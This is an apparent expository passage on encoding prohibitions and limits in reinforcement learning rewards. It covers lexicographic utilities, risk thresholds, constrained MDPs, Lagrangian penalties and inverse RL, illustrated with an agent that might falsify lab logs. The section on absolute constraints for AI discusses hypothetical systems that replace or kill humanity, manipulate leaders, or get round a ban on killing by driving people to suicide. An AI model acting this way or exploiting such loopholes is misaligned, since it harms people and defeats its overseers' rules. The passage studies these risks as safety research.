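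Philosophers who place no limits on what counts as an outcome can still convert rules about what is possible. They treat "the agent tidied the log and could have restored it" and "the agent tidied the log and could not have restored it" as different outcomes. A developer can do the same by recording in the state whether a change is reversible, but first needs a program that can determine this.

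## Can an absolute prohibition survive uncertainty?

An agent that knew what each act would do could follow "never falsify a record" by ruling out every act that would falsify one. In practice, a backup sensor may be faulty, or the network may garble a true reading on its way to the log, so the designer has to decide what the prohibition requires when an act might violate it. For simplicity, suppose that any false entry counts as a violation, even if unintentional.

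### Finite and infinite penalties

Suppose an act gains 10 and has a probability p of producing a false entry, which carries a penalty of K. The agent will reject the act only if the expected penalty, pK, is greater than 10. If K is one million, the agent will accept any risk below one in 100,000. In general, it will accept a risk of up to G/K for a gain of G, so raising K lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. If G is greater than K, the agent will make an entry that it knows to be false.

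A finite penalty may still be enough when the environment is known and fixed, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) acknowledge in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Suppose no policy in the laboratory gains more than 10 over another, and the risks of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. A penalty above 10,000 then always puts the safer policy first. But this can fail if someone installs a new sensor that is only slightly riskier than the old one, because the difference in risk may be less than 0.001.

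An infinite penalty rules out every risky act as long as a risk-free one is available, but it can't rank acts that all carry some risk. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor who has three medicines that cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for one, 1% for another and a tiny fraction of 1% for the last. If a death has infinite disvalue, any chance of a death does too. All three medicines then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor may give any of them.

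### Several scores instead of one

Hausner's theorem, which drops the continuity axiom, offers a way to give safety priority without infinite numbers. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by a lexicographic utility, which is an ordered list of scores. The agent averages each score over the possible outcomes, then compares the averages in order, using a later one only when all the earlier ones tie. The designer can therefore add any multiple of an earlier score to a later one without changing the ranking. If preferences also satisfy continuity, one score is enough.

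The theorem doesn't say how many scores a designer needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough under an axiom they call Safety First. Let o† be an unsafe outcome, and let p and q be any lotteries over safe outcomes. For every ε above zero, the axiom requires

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q

Adding any chance of the unsafe outcome to a safe lottery makes it worse than every safe lottery. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, so they have an ordinary utility function u′. Each safe outcome o gets the scores (0, u′(o)), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). A lottery's average first score is therefore minus the probability of the unsafe outcome.

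In the table, closing the log gains 10. The two penalty columns include this gain even if the entry is false, but the last column includes it only if the entry is true.

| Act | Risk of a false entry | Penalty of 1,000 | Infinite penalty | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the log open | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Read the backup sensor over the network | 0.1% | 9 | −∞ | (−0.001, 9.99) |
| Estimate the missing reading | 20% | −190 | −∞ | (−0.2, 8) |

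The finite penalty favours reading the backup sensor, while the two scores favour leaving the log open. If the agent has to close the log, the two scores rank reading the backup sensor above using an estimate, but the infinite penalty does not.

To extend this to sequences of steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Memorylessness. Each step must either leave the ranking of what follows unchanged or make everything after it irrelevant. For a safe step e that doesn't end the run, followed by a sequence τ, the scores are

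u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

Here r(e) is the reward for the step, γ(e) is its discount, and 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose the record-keeper earns 10 by closing today's log, and the discount is 0.9. Tomorrow's log has a 1% risk of a false entry and otherwise also earns 10.

- Tomorrow alone: (−0.01, 0.99 × 10) = (−0.01, 9.9)
- Today and tomorrow: (−0.01, 0.99 × 10 + 0.9 × 9.9) = (−0.01, 18.81)

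Today's reward counts for only 99% of its value because a violation tomorrow would cancel it. Any violation ends the run and gives all of it the scores (−1, 0), so under this utility one false entry scores the same as five. With the faulty data-entry routine described earlier, making one false entry now would score the same as refusing, although the rule requires the agent to refuse.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that every finite decision process with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The agent doesn't need to randomise or remember the past. The same is true with ordinary rewards, but not always in constrained decision processes. The proof assumes that every score discounts the future. The two-part utility above doesn't discount violations, so the proof applies to it only if the designer makes late violations count slightly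 less than early ones.

### When tiny risks decide everything

In the table, reading the backup sensor ranks below leaving the log open because of a 0.1% risk. It would still rank lower if the risk were one in a billion and the gain were a million. Martin Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. The drive has a tiny chance of killing someone, so an agent that gives lives lexical priority over headaches would have to stay home, no matter how many headaches the painkillers would cure.

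The problem remains when every option is risky, because the agent must then choose the least risky one, no matter how much worse it is for the task. An agent that estimates risks to many decimal places will almost never find an exact tie, so the second score, which covers the whole task, will hardly ever affect its behaviour. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when goals can't be traded off, and say that such cases may be less common in practice.

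*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that any theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another has to say what an agent should do when an act has only some probability of violating the prohibition. There are three natural answers.

- **Forbid any risk.** Almost every act has some chance of breaking a promise the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid everything.
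- **Forbid only certain violations.** Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.
- **Forbid risks above a threshold.** Several acts can each be below the threshold while their combined risk is above it.

Huemer argues that defenders of absolute rules can't avoid this choice by prohibiting only intentional harm. Agents seem to know their own intentions, but they can intend to harm someone without being sure that the person is innocent. The rule therefore still needs a threshold for how probable the person's innocence must be before the harm is forbidden. Similarly, a rule against intentionally entering false readings leaves open how sure the record-keeper must be that a reading is true.

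### Why thresholds don't add up

Suppose the designer forbids any act with more than a 1% risk of a false entry. The record-keeper makes 100 independent entries, each with a 0.9% risk. Every entry is within the limit, but the chance of at least one false entry is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. If the designer applies the 1% limit to the whole series instead, the series is forbidden even though each entry is allowed on its own.

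Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their main example, a skier is about to kill several people, and shooting the skier is the only way to save them. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose, and Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid the shooting if the threat is unintentional. Suppose the absolutist forbids shooting whenever the probability that the threat is unintentional exceeds some threshold. With two such skiers, that probability could be just below the threshold for each, while the probability that at least one of the threats is unintentional is above it.

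Huemer states the problem using a principle called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effects of the other. For example, a bomb disposal expert may be able to cut either of two wires safely but not both. The record-keeper's entries don't affect one another in this way.

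The designer could reject the principle and limit the agent's total risk. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, assuming an absolute prohibition on punishing the innocent. Suppose the limit is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%. At that level of risk, about 1,000 convictions would use up the limit, and a million would punish about ten innocent people. A total limit would therefore forbid almost any large justice system, even a careful one.

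It is also unclear whose risks should count towards the total. If everyone's risks count, each conviction raises the standard of proof for later juries. If only a jury's own risks count, Huemer notes, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of guilt, while another jury might need to be only 95% sure. A developer who runs copies of one agent in many laboratories faces the same choice. A shared limit lets each copy do very little, while a separate limit for each copy lets the total risk grow with the number of copies.

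Another option is to limit the risk to each potential victim. Huemer imagines a 10% limit and a soldier who can end a war, saving many more lives than are lost. Shooting one particular person has a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent person, so it breaks the limit. Destroying one of ten cities at random would certainly kill a million innocent people, but the limit allows it because each person in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

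### Which prohibitions survive

Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that these difficulties affect every absolute rule that judges an act by its own risk without considering the alternatives. If such a rule permits some risks and forbids others, it needs a fixed limit, and its verdicts then depend on whether the acts are described separately or as a single plan. It also can't favor the smaller of two forbidden risks. With a limit of 1%, it forbids both a 20% risk and a 50% risk, even if the agent has to take one of them.

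Two kinds of absolute rule avoid these results. One uses lexicographic scores, but then even a tiny risk of a violation outweighs any amount of good. The other caps the total value of good outcomes below the disvalue of a violation. No amount of good can then justify a violation that is certain to happen, but enough good can still justify a small risk of one.

If the reward for each step has an upper bound, the discounted total already has one too. If each step earns between 0 and 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, a whole run is worth at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. With a penalty of 10,000 for a false entry, no gain can justify an immediate risk above 1%, unless taking it prevents later violations. This also solves the problem of the 100 entries. Each has an expected penalty of 90 and earns at most 10, so the record-keeper rejects them both separately and as a plan. Bounded value lets an ordinary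 reward express "never knowingly make a false entry, whatever the gain", but not "never risk one". The acceptable risk is lower for smaller gains, at most 0.1% for a gain of 10.

The main objection is that a bound makes each additional benefit count for less. Martin Smith points out that this gives different weight to different people's wellbeing. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on whether the agent also does wrong. For example, torturing a child to make others happy may take away some or all of the moral value of their happiness. This is a reason to discount benefits that come from a violation, but it doesn't explain why honestly closing the hundredth log should matter less than closing the first.

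Martin Smith prefers to combine lexicographic scores with permission to ignore tiny risks. But whether a risk is tiny can depend on how the agent describes the outcomes. In one of Smith's cases, one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned, and the agent may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 5 million. If the agent lists two outcomes, "poisoned" and "harmless", it can ignore the poison. If it lists a separate outcome for each pill, every outcome has a probability of one in 10 million, so the agent could ignore them all and have nothing left to evaluate. Smith's solution is to let the agent ignore outcomes because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable.

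Huemer would give up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts against it with weight pW. This is again a finite penalty, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any violation. Huemer sees no clear evidence for the absolutist view over this one.

### Decision theory for duties

Even a rule without absolute priority needs an account of how to act under uncertainty. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, find that standard decision theory can represent plausible versions of the main alternatives to consequentialism, but other versions are harder to represent. They conclude that decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, though it is not necessarily ethically neutral.

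In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar also argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory shouldn't put off philosophers who believe in duties. But he criticises the model of Colyvan, Cox and Steele for leaving no room for options to do less than the best, or for acts that go beyond duty. Such options, like stopping in the freezer example, don't fit an agent that maximises a single quantity, so Lazar changes the rule for choosing acts as well as the values the agent assigns to them.

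Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, distinguishes two possible aims for an uncertain agent. It could try to do what would be permissible if it knew all the facts, or to satisfy the moral reasons that make acts permissible or impermissible. Suppose the record-keeper must choose between a 2% risk of getting one reading wrong and a 1% risk of corrupting a month of readings. If it only wants to avoid doing something impermissible, it should take the 1% risk. If it considers how strong the reasons are, it should probably take the 2% risk, because getting one reading wrong is much less serious. A reward that penalizes every violation equally favors the 1% risk, perhaps without the designer noticing.

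### Should AI systems have absolute constraints?

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that a few absolute constraints would make advanced AI systems safer whether or not moral absolutism is true. Suppose a system concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either its designers would want this, or the system has the wrong goals. If the first explanation has a prior probability of one in a billion and the second has one in 10,000, the odds are 100,000 to 1 that the system is wrong. A prohibition on such acts would therefore almost always prevent a mistake.

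A constraint could also stop a system whose calculations are correct. Barrington imagines an AI that could support a million new beings, each ten times happier than a human, with the resources needed to make 100 people happy. If it maximises wellbeing, it has a reason to replace humanity. The designers could train it to believe that humans are more valuable than any number of these beings. But if this belief is false, the system might discover the error or draw dangerous conclusions from the belief. A constraint lets the system keep accurate beliefs and still refuse to replace humanity. Constraints would also help systems that learn by trying new acts, since some acts are too dangerous to try even once.

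To handle risk, Barrington proposes rounding the expected amount of wrongdoing. Suppose the record-keeper rounds to the nearest 0.02 false entries.

- A 0.9% risk of one false entry rounds to 0, so benefits can justify it.
- A 1.1% risk of one false entry rounds to 0.02, so the act loses to any act that rounds to 0.
- A 0.8% risk of ten false entries comes to 0.08, so it also loses.
- Risks of 30% and 30.1% of one false entry both round to 0.3, so the benefits decide between them.

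Rounding therefore takes into account how much harm an act might do, and it doesn't let a negligible difference in risk override everything else. But it still permits each of the 100 entries with a 0.9% risk. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk, but then whether an entry is permitted depends on the agent's past, as with the juries.

Rounding also has a problem that lexicographic scores avoid. In an example by Barrington, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only scares her. If a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, Ronnie ought to shoot, provided enough lives are at stake. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he ought not to shoot, whichever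 it was. This violates the Sure Thing Principle, a relative of independence. It would also give Ronnie a reason not to look inside the revolver. Barrington accepts the violation because the 1% chance that chamber 1 is loaded is too low for the prohibition to apply but high enough for the possible benefit to count.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that adding absolute prohibitions is an easy way to make an AI system safe. A ban on any risk of harm would stop the system from acting at all. A risk threshold doesn't rank two forbidden acts by how bad they are, although a system forced to cause either 1,000 deaths or human extinction must choose the 1,000 deaths. Rounding answers this objection, because extinction has a far higher expected number of deaths. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, sets out criteria for a satisfactory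 theory, including that agents should minimise the severity of violations. D'Alessandro says that no theory has yet won wide acceptance.

D'Alessandro also argues that widely held rule-based moral theories can recommend unsafe acts. Many of them treat causing harm as much worse than failing to provide a benefit. A new person will experience both pain and pleasure, and the pleasure may not be great enough to make up for the pain if harm counts for so much more. An AI system that reasons this way could conclude that creating people is wrong.

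Suppose the system also expects humans to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds. If its aim is to minimise its own future violations, it might disable or kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more. This ranking, which counts the agent's own violations at any time, is the one that failed with the faulty data-entry routine. A rule about what the agent does now would forbid the killing, but D'Alessandro points out that it might still let the system persuade a small group of leaders that humanity should stop having children.

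Other rule-based theories have different problems. Some philosophers deny that many deaths are worse than one, and one proposal for theories that take this view is to choose whom to save by a weighted lottery. D'Alessandro notes that a system using this lottery to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population would have a one in three chance of choosing extinction.

These examples are stronger evidence against giving an AI system a complete moral theory than against Barrington's proposal to add a few constraints to its other goals. D'Alessandro favours putting safety first and accepts that some moral rules may produce safe behaviour. Under both proposals, a capable system may look for harmful acts that the rules don't cover. Barrington's example is a system that is forbidden to kill people and instead makes their lives so miserable that they kill themselves. Neither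 lexicographic scores nor rounding can prevent this, because the designer has to define a violation before the system can estimate the risk of one.

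## Can a limit be replaced by a penalty?

Many rules set a limit instead of forbidding something outright. A tolerant designer might accept some false entries in the freezer log as long as there are few enough of them. Researchers model such a task as a constrained decision process, which is a Markov decision process with several reward functions r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. The agent maximises the expected return from r₀ while keeping the expected return from each of the others at or above a threshold θᵢ:

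maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

Limits on bad things take the same form. If r₁ is −1 for each false entry, the earlier limit of 0.5 expected false entries becomes a threshold of −0.5.

The usual way to turn limits into a single objective is to add them to the reward, each with a penalty weight λᵢ of zero or more. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J₀(π) + λ₁(J₁(π) − θ₁) + … + λₙ(Jₙ(π) − θₙ)

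Once the designer has chosen the weights, the thresholds only subtract a constant that is the same for every policy. The agent then faces an ordinary problem with the single reward r₀ + λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ.

### The right value but not the right policy

A policy that respects every limit makes each bracket in the Lagrangian zero or more. For any choice of weights, the highest value of the Lagrangian is therefore an upper bound on the return of the best permitted policy. The lowest of these bounds equals that return, a result called strong duality. With the weights that give the lowest bound, the best permitted policy maximises the weighted reward. However, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains that other policies may maximise it too, including some that break the limits, so maximising the weighted reward can still produce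 a policy that isn't permitted.

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example with two states, left and right. On the right, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 under both r₀ and r₁. On the left, it can stay and earn 0 under both, or move right and earn 1 under r₀ but −1 under r₁. Future rewards have no weight (γ = 0), and the threshold for r₁ is 0.

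The example also applies to the laboratory. On the right, the log is complete and the record-keeper closes it honestly. On the left, a reading is missing and the sensor is broken, so the record-keeper can leave the log open (stay) or invent the reading and close it (move). r₀ counts closed logs, and r₁ counts honest logs minus falsified ones. The limit is that falsified logs must not outnumber honest ones on average.

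Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, and let p be the probability that it stays there.

- J₀ = 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p) = 1 − 0.75p
- J₁ = 0.25 − 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.5

The limit requires p to be at least 2/3. J₀ falls as p rises, so the best permitted policy stays with probability exactly 2/3 and has a return of 0.5. Under this policy, the record-keeper closes a quarter of all logs honestly, falsifies a quarter and leaves half open.

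With a penalty weight λ, moving from the left earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0.

| Penalty weight | What the agent does on the left | J₀ | J₁ | Highest value of the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always moves | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Always moves | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Anything | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Always stays | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The lowest bound is 0.5, at a weight of 1, and it equals the best permitted return. But at that weight moving and staying both earn 0, so the 2/3 policy scores the same as always moving, which breaks the limit, and always staying, which closes only half as many logs as the limit allows. The 2/3 policy is not optimal at any other weight.

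A designer can still use duality to find out how much a stricter limit would reduce the best permitted return. Here, the weight of 1 means that raising the threshold by 0.1 would lower that return by 0.1.

### Why the best policy needs chance

Unlike an ordinary reward, a limit can require the best policy to randomise and to depend on the starting state. In the example, always moving gives the returns (1, −0.5) and always staying gives (0.25, 0.25). Randomising between them can give any point on the line segment between these two points, and the limit cuts the segment partway along. A weighted sum of the two returns is either highest at one end of the segment or constant along it, so any weight that makes a point in the middle optimal also makes both ends optimal.

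Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays. Yet Alice should also randomise equally, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit any other choice. Similarly, the right policy for a constrained problem must remain a good choice even if someone changes the penalty weights in response to it.

With n limits, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári thinks it is often hard to get people to accept randomising, because it raises questions of accountability and explainability. A record-keeper that decides at random whether to invent a reading would be difficult to defend. But ruling out randomising halves the best permitted return in the example, from 0.5 to 0.25, and makes it NP-hard to check whether any policy meets the limits. Linear programming finds the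 best policy if the agent may randomise, all the rewards share one discount factor, and the designer knows the environment.

The best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start. When the probability β of starting on the left is above 0.5, the agent should stay with probability (2β − 1)/β, which is 1/3 at β = 0.6, 2/3 at β = 0.75 and 1 at β = 1. What the record-keeper should do about a missing reading thus depends on how often logs are complete on other days, and this dependence is how a limit on averages violates the independence axiom. A policy that is right in one laboratory can therefore be wrong in another. If the designer works out the policy for a laboratory where 60% of logs have a gap and uses it where 75% do, the record-keeper falsifies half of all logs and honestly closes only a quarter.

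A limit of zero is easier to replace with a penalty. Suppose r₁ is −1 for each falsified log and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0. The best permitted policy then always leaves incomplete logs open, and any penalty weight above 1 makes it the only optimal policy. Finite penalties that can enforce a limit of zero in a fixed environment may therefore be unable to enforce a limit that allows some violations.

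### Rewards that change during learning

Constrained decision processes belong to a larger class called convex decision processes. In these, the agent minimises a convex function of how often it takes each action in each state, instead of maximising a weighted sum of those frequencies. Convex means that the function's value for a mixture of two policies is never higher than the average of its values for the two policies.

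Suppose an agent should inspect two freezers equally often, so its objective is to minimize (f₁ − f₂)², where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of its inspections that go to each. With a fixed reward, the agent will inspect only the freezer with the higher reward, or find every split equally good if the rewards are the same. The solution is to treat learning as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward, setting it higher for whichever freezer the agent has inspected less. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but its reward is not the objective.

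Szepesvári handles limits with a learning algorithm that raises a penalty weight when the policy breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare, while changing the policy in small steps. In a simulation with one state, where the policy should take a costly action exactly half the time, the policy settled on that rate when the weight changed faster than the policy. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between always and never taking the action. Szepesvári says that nearly all papers on learning under limits that use two speeds make the policy change faster, and that he has not seen a complete proof that making the weight change faster works in general.

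### Carrying the penalty weight in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policy keep switching and show that the agent's behaviour can respect the limits anyway. Their example is a monitoring task with a base and two regions. From the base, the agent must go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. The task is to spend at least a third of the time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

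Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task, but using fixed weights does not. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays forever in the region with that weight. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

Their method makes the weights part of the state.

1. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of state and weights. The weights don't change in response to its behaviour at this stage.
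2. After training, the agent acts for a short period under the current weights.
3. The program then updates each weight to max(0, λ − η(r̄ − c)), where r̄ is the average reward in that period, c is the threshold and η is the step size.
4. The agent continues with the new weights.

Each weight records how far the agent has fallen short. The researchers prove that the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one, and that the expected average of the main reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a reward can be from its threshold. The proof requires that some policy meets every limit by some margin, and that the average reward in each period is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average.

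In a simulation of the monitoring task, the agent alternated between never staying in a region and always staying there. Neither policy solves the task alone, but in the long run the agent spent a third of its time in the region. In a larger simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four limits in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

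With this method, a developer can't stop the updates and deploy the resulting policy, so the agent has to keep adjusting the weight for as long as it operates. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages. In the laboratory, the record-keeper would alternate between periods of inventing every missing reading and periods of leaving every incomplete log open. Honest logs would lower the weight and so allow more false entries later, though only to a limited extent because the weight can't fall below zero. A guarantee about averages may be acceptable for time spent in a region, but not for harms that later good behaviour can't undo.

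For a limit on a single run, such as a yearly maximum of three false entries, the state can instead track the remaining allowance, as a reward machine does. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the allowance runs out. The paper's own method keeps the reward finite by subtracting from it each change in a potential, which is a function of the running total. These changes cancel when added up, as the changes in utility do in the conversion by Bowling and colleagues.

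An agent may need a penalty as well as memory. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an agent in a grid world performed well while staying within its limit only when it had both. In a simulated driving task, an agent with only memory learned a policy that was safe but too cautious, and adding a penalty that changed during learning corrected this.

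### The dispute over "reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, expressed as a single number. In their view, this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that solving the general problem will also solve the special ones.

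Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one item, so methods for lists also work for single rewards, but not the reverse. They add that weighted sums can't reach every good trade-off, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering.

Some trade-offs can't be selected by any choice of weights, but an agent that can randomise may be able to do better than them anyway. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for speed and accuracy. If the two weights add up to 1, the middle policy always earns 4 and the better of the two extreme policies earns at least 5, so the middle policy is never selected. But an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the extremes averages (5, 5), which beats the middle policy on both measures. This limitation therefore matters most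 when the agent can't randomise, or when every run has to be both reasonably fast and reasonably accurate.

Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives such as hunger and thirst. Pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so they argue that one signal couldn't combine the two. This is weaker evidence, because a single reward could depend on how hungry or injured the animal is. Their more practical argument is that an agent that receives separate rewards can learn in advance how to act under different weightings, and switch almost at once when its designer's priorities change. The monitoring agent does this whenever its weights change.

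The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising reward could produce intelligent abilities, and Vamplew and colleagues agree that it could produce some, such as learning and imitation. Szepesvári's example concerns whether a fixed reward can convey a particular limit, and even a highly intelligent agent could get no usable instruction from a penalty weight of 1. Vamplew and colleagues think that even if a single reward were enough for general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be too high. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with limits, but still recommends working on single-reward methods first because the repairs use them as components.

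### Limits in deep learning

Penalties are common in neural network training. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Its first example, which needs no decision process, is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c changes the task to minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1 the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit, and for any c above 1 it is 0, which goes much further than the limit requires. At c = 1 these two answers tie, so no value of c makes arcsin ε optimal.

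They prefer weights that change during training, as in Szepesvári's repair. The simplest version of that method fails to converge on this problem, but damping the changes gave the right answer at every limit they tried.

Their second objection is the effort needed to find a good penalty weight. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they let the weights change during training and used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that met the limit most closely. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, but they show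 that such a weight is harder to find, and each attempt takes a full training run. Changing the weights added about 5% to the training time in this experiment and under 2% in another. Both experiments were small, with training runs of about six seconds and eight minutes.

The third objection is about accountability. A stated limit is either met or not, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that should never produce an unsafe response. Under a fixed penalty, it may produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, although nobody decided to allow this. They cite *Safe RLHF*, a method for training language models on human feedback, as a case where developers set safety thresholds and let the weights adjust. But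 a threshold on an average safety score still lets very safe answers make up for some harmful ones, just as honest logs make up for falsified ones in Szepesvári's example.

Ramirez and colleagues still consider a penalty suitable for a mild preference or a quantity with no clear threshold. They also acknowledge that training with limits can oscillate, and that a model can meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, although penalties don't solve that problem either.

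### Keeping the rule outside the reward

A designer can also keep the rule as it is and search only among policies that obey it. Makarova and Abbas (2025) do this in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They write rules with probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.5, reach the goal and avoid the pit". In one of their examples, a home care robot is rewarded for quickly reminding someone to take medication, helping with a shower and making breakfast. Separate rules require breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days.

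Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the rule. It then goes through the states one at a time, considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and switches to one of these if it earns more reward. They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the rule and can't be improved by a permitted change in any single state. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires several changes at once. In a four-state environment, the algorithm found the best policy for both rules they tested. In a six-state grid, it stopped at a worse policy both times. Adding random changes helped, but for the harder rule in the grid, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

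The algorithm considers only policies that always take the same action in a given state. In Szepesvári's example, this restriction would force the record-keeper to leave every incomplete log open, even though the limit allows it to close a third of them.

Makarova and Abbas also discuss whether their rule is really a second reward. In their logic, an agent ought to do whatever holds when it acts optimally, so each obligation corresponds to a reward that the designer never writes down. They suspect that for some rules this reward could not be Markov and would have to score whole histories. Someone would then have to specify which histories should score highly, and would naturally do so by stating the rule in logic. But a designer who has stated the rule no longer needs the reward, which makes the reward much like the "explanatory fifth wheel" that Hurley finds in rankings derived from verdicts.

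## Can a reward be recovered from a policy that follows rules?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, even if nobody wrote that reward down. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the task as finding a reward function that makes a policy optimal, given the environment and either the policy itself or examples of an agent following it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why a reward can be more useful than a copy of the policy. The learner may have to outperform the person it learns from or work in a new environment, or people may want to understand what it is doing.

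The task has too many solutions. Two rewards discussed earlier, the copying reward and a reward of zero everywhere, are available for any policy.

More plausible rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose the record-keeper has refused every offer of extra reward for falsifying a record, and the largest offer was 10. A penalty of 11 for falsifying would explain the refusals, because accepting the largest offer would have returned 10 − 11 = −1 and refusing returned 0. A penalty of one million would explain them equally well, and so would an absolute prohibition. If the next offer is 100, an agent with the first penalty falsifies the record for a return of 89, while an agent with the second refuses because accepting would return −999,900. Each refusal sets only a lower bound on the penalty, so no finite list of refusals can show that a prohibition is absolute.

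### Rewards that look different and act the same

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a whole family of changes to a reward never affects which policies are optimal. Choose any function F that gives each state a number, with F = 0 in states where a run ends, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γF(s′) − F(s)

This is called potential-based shaping. In the sum of discounted rewards, the γF(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γF(s₁) from the second, and so on along the run. Only −F(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀.

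This example uses the earlier laboratory reward with a penalty of 15. F is −30 while a reading is missing and 0 in every other state.

| Policy | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0, then 10 | 9 | 30, then 10 | 39 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Falsify | −5 | −5 | 25 | 25 |

Every return rises by 30, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But an observer who recovered the shaped reward would see a reward of 25 for falsifying, and could easily conclude that someone was rewarding false entries. The sign of a single recovered reward therefore doesn't show what the original objective prohibited.

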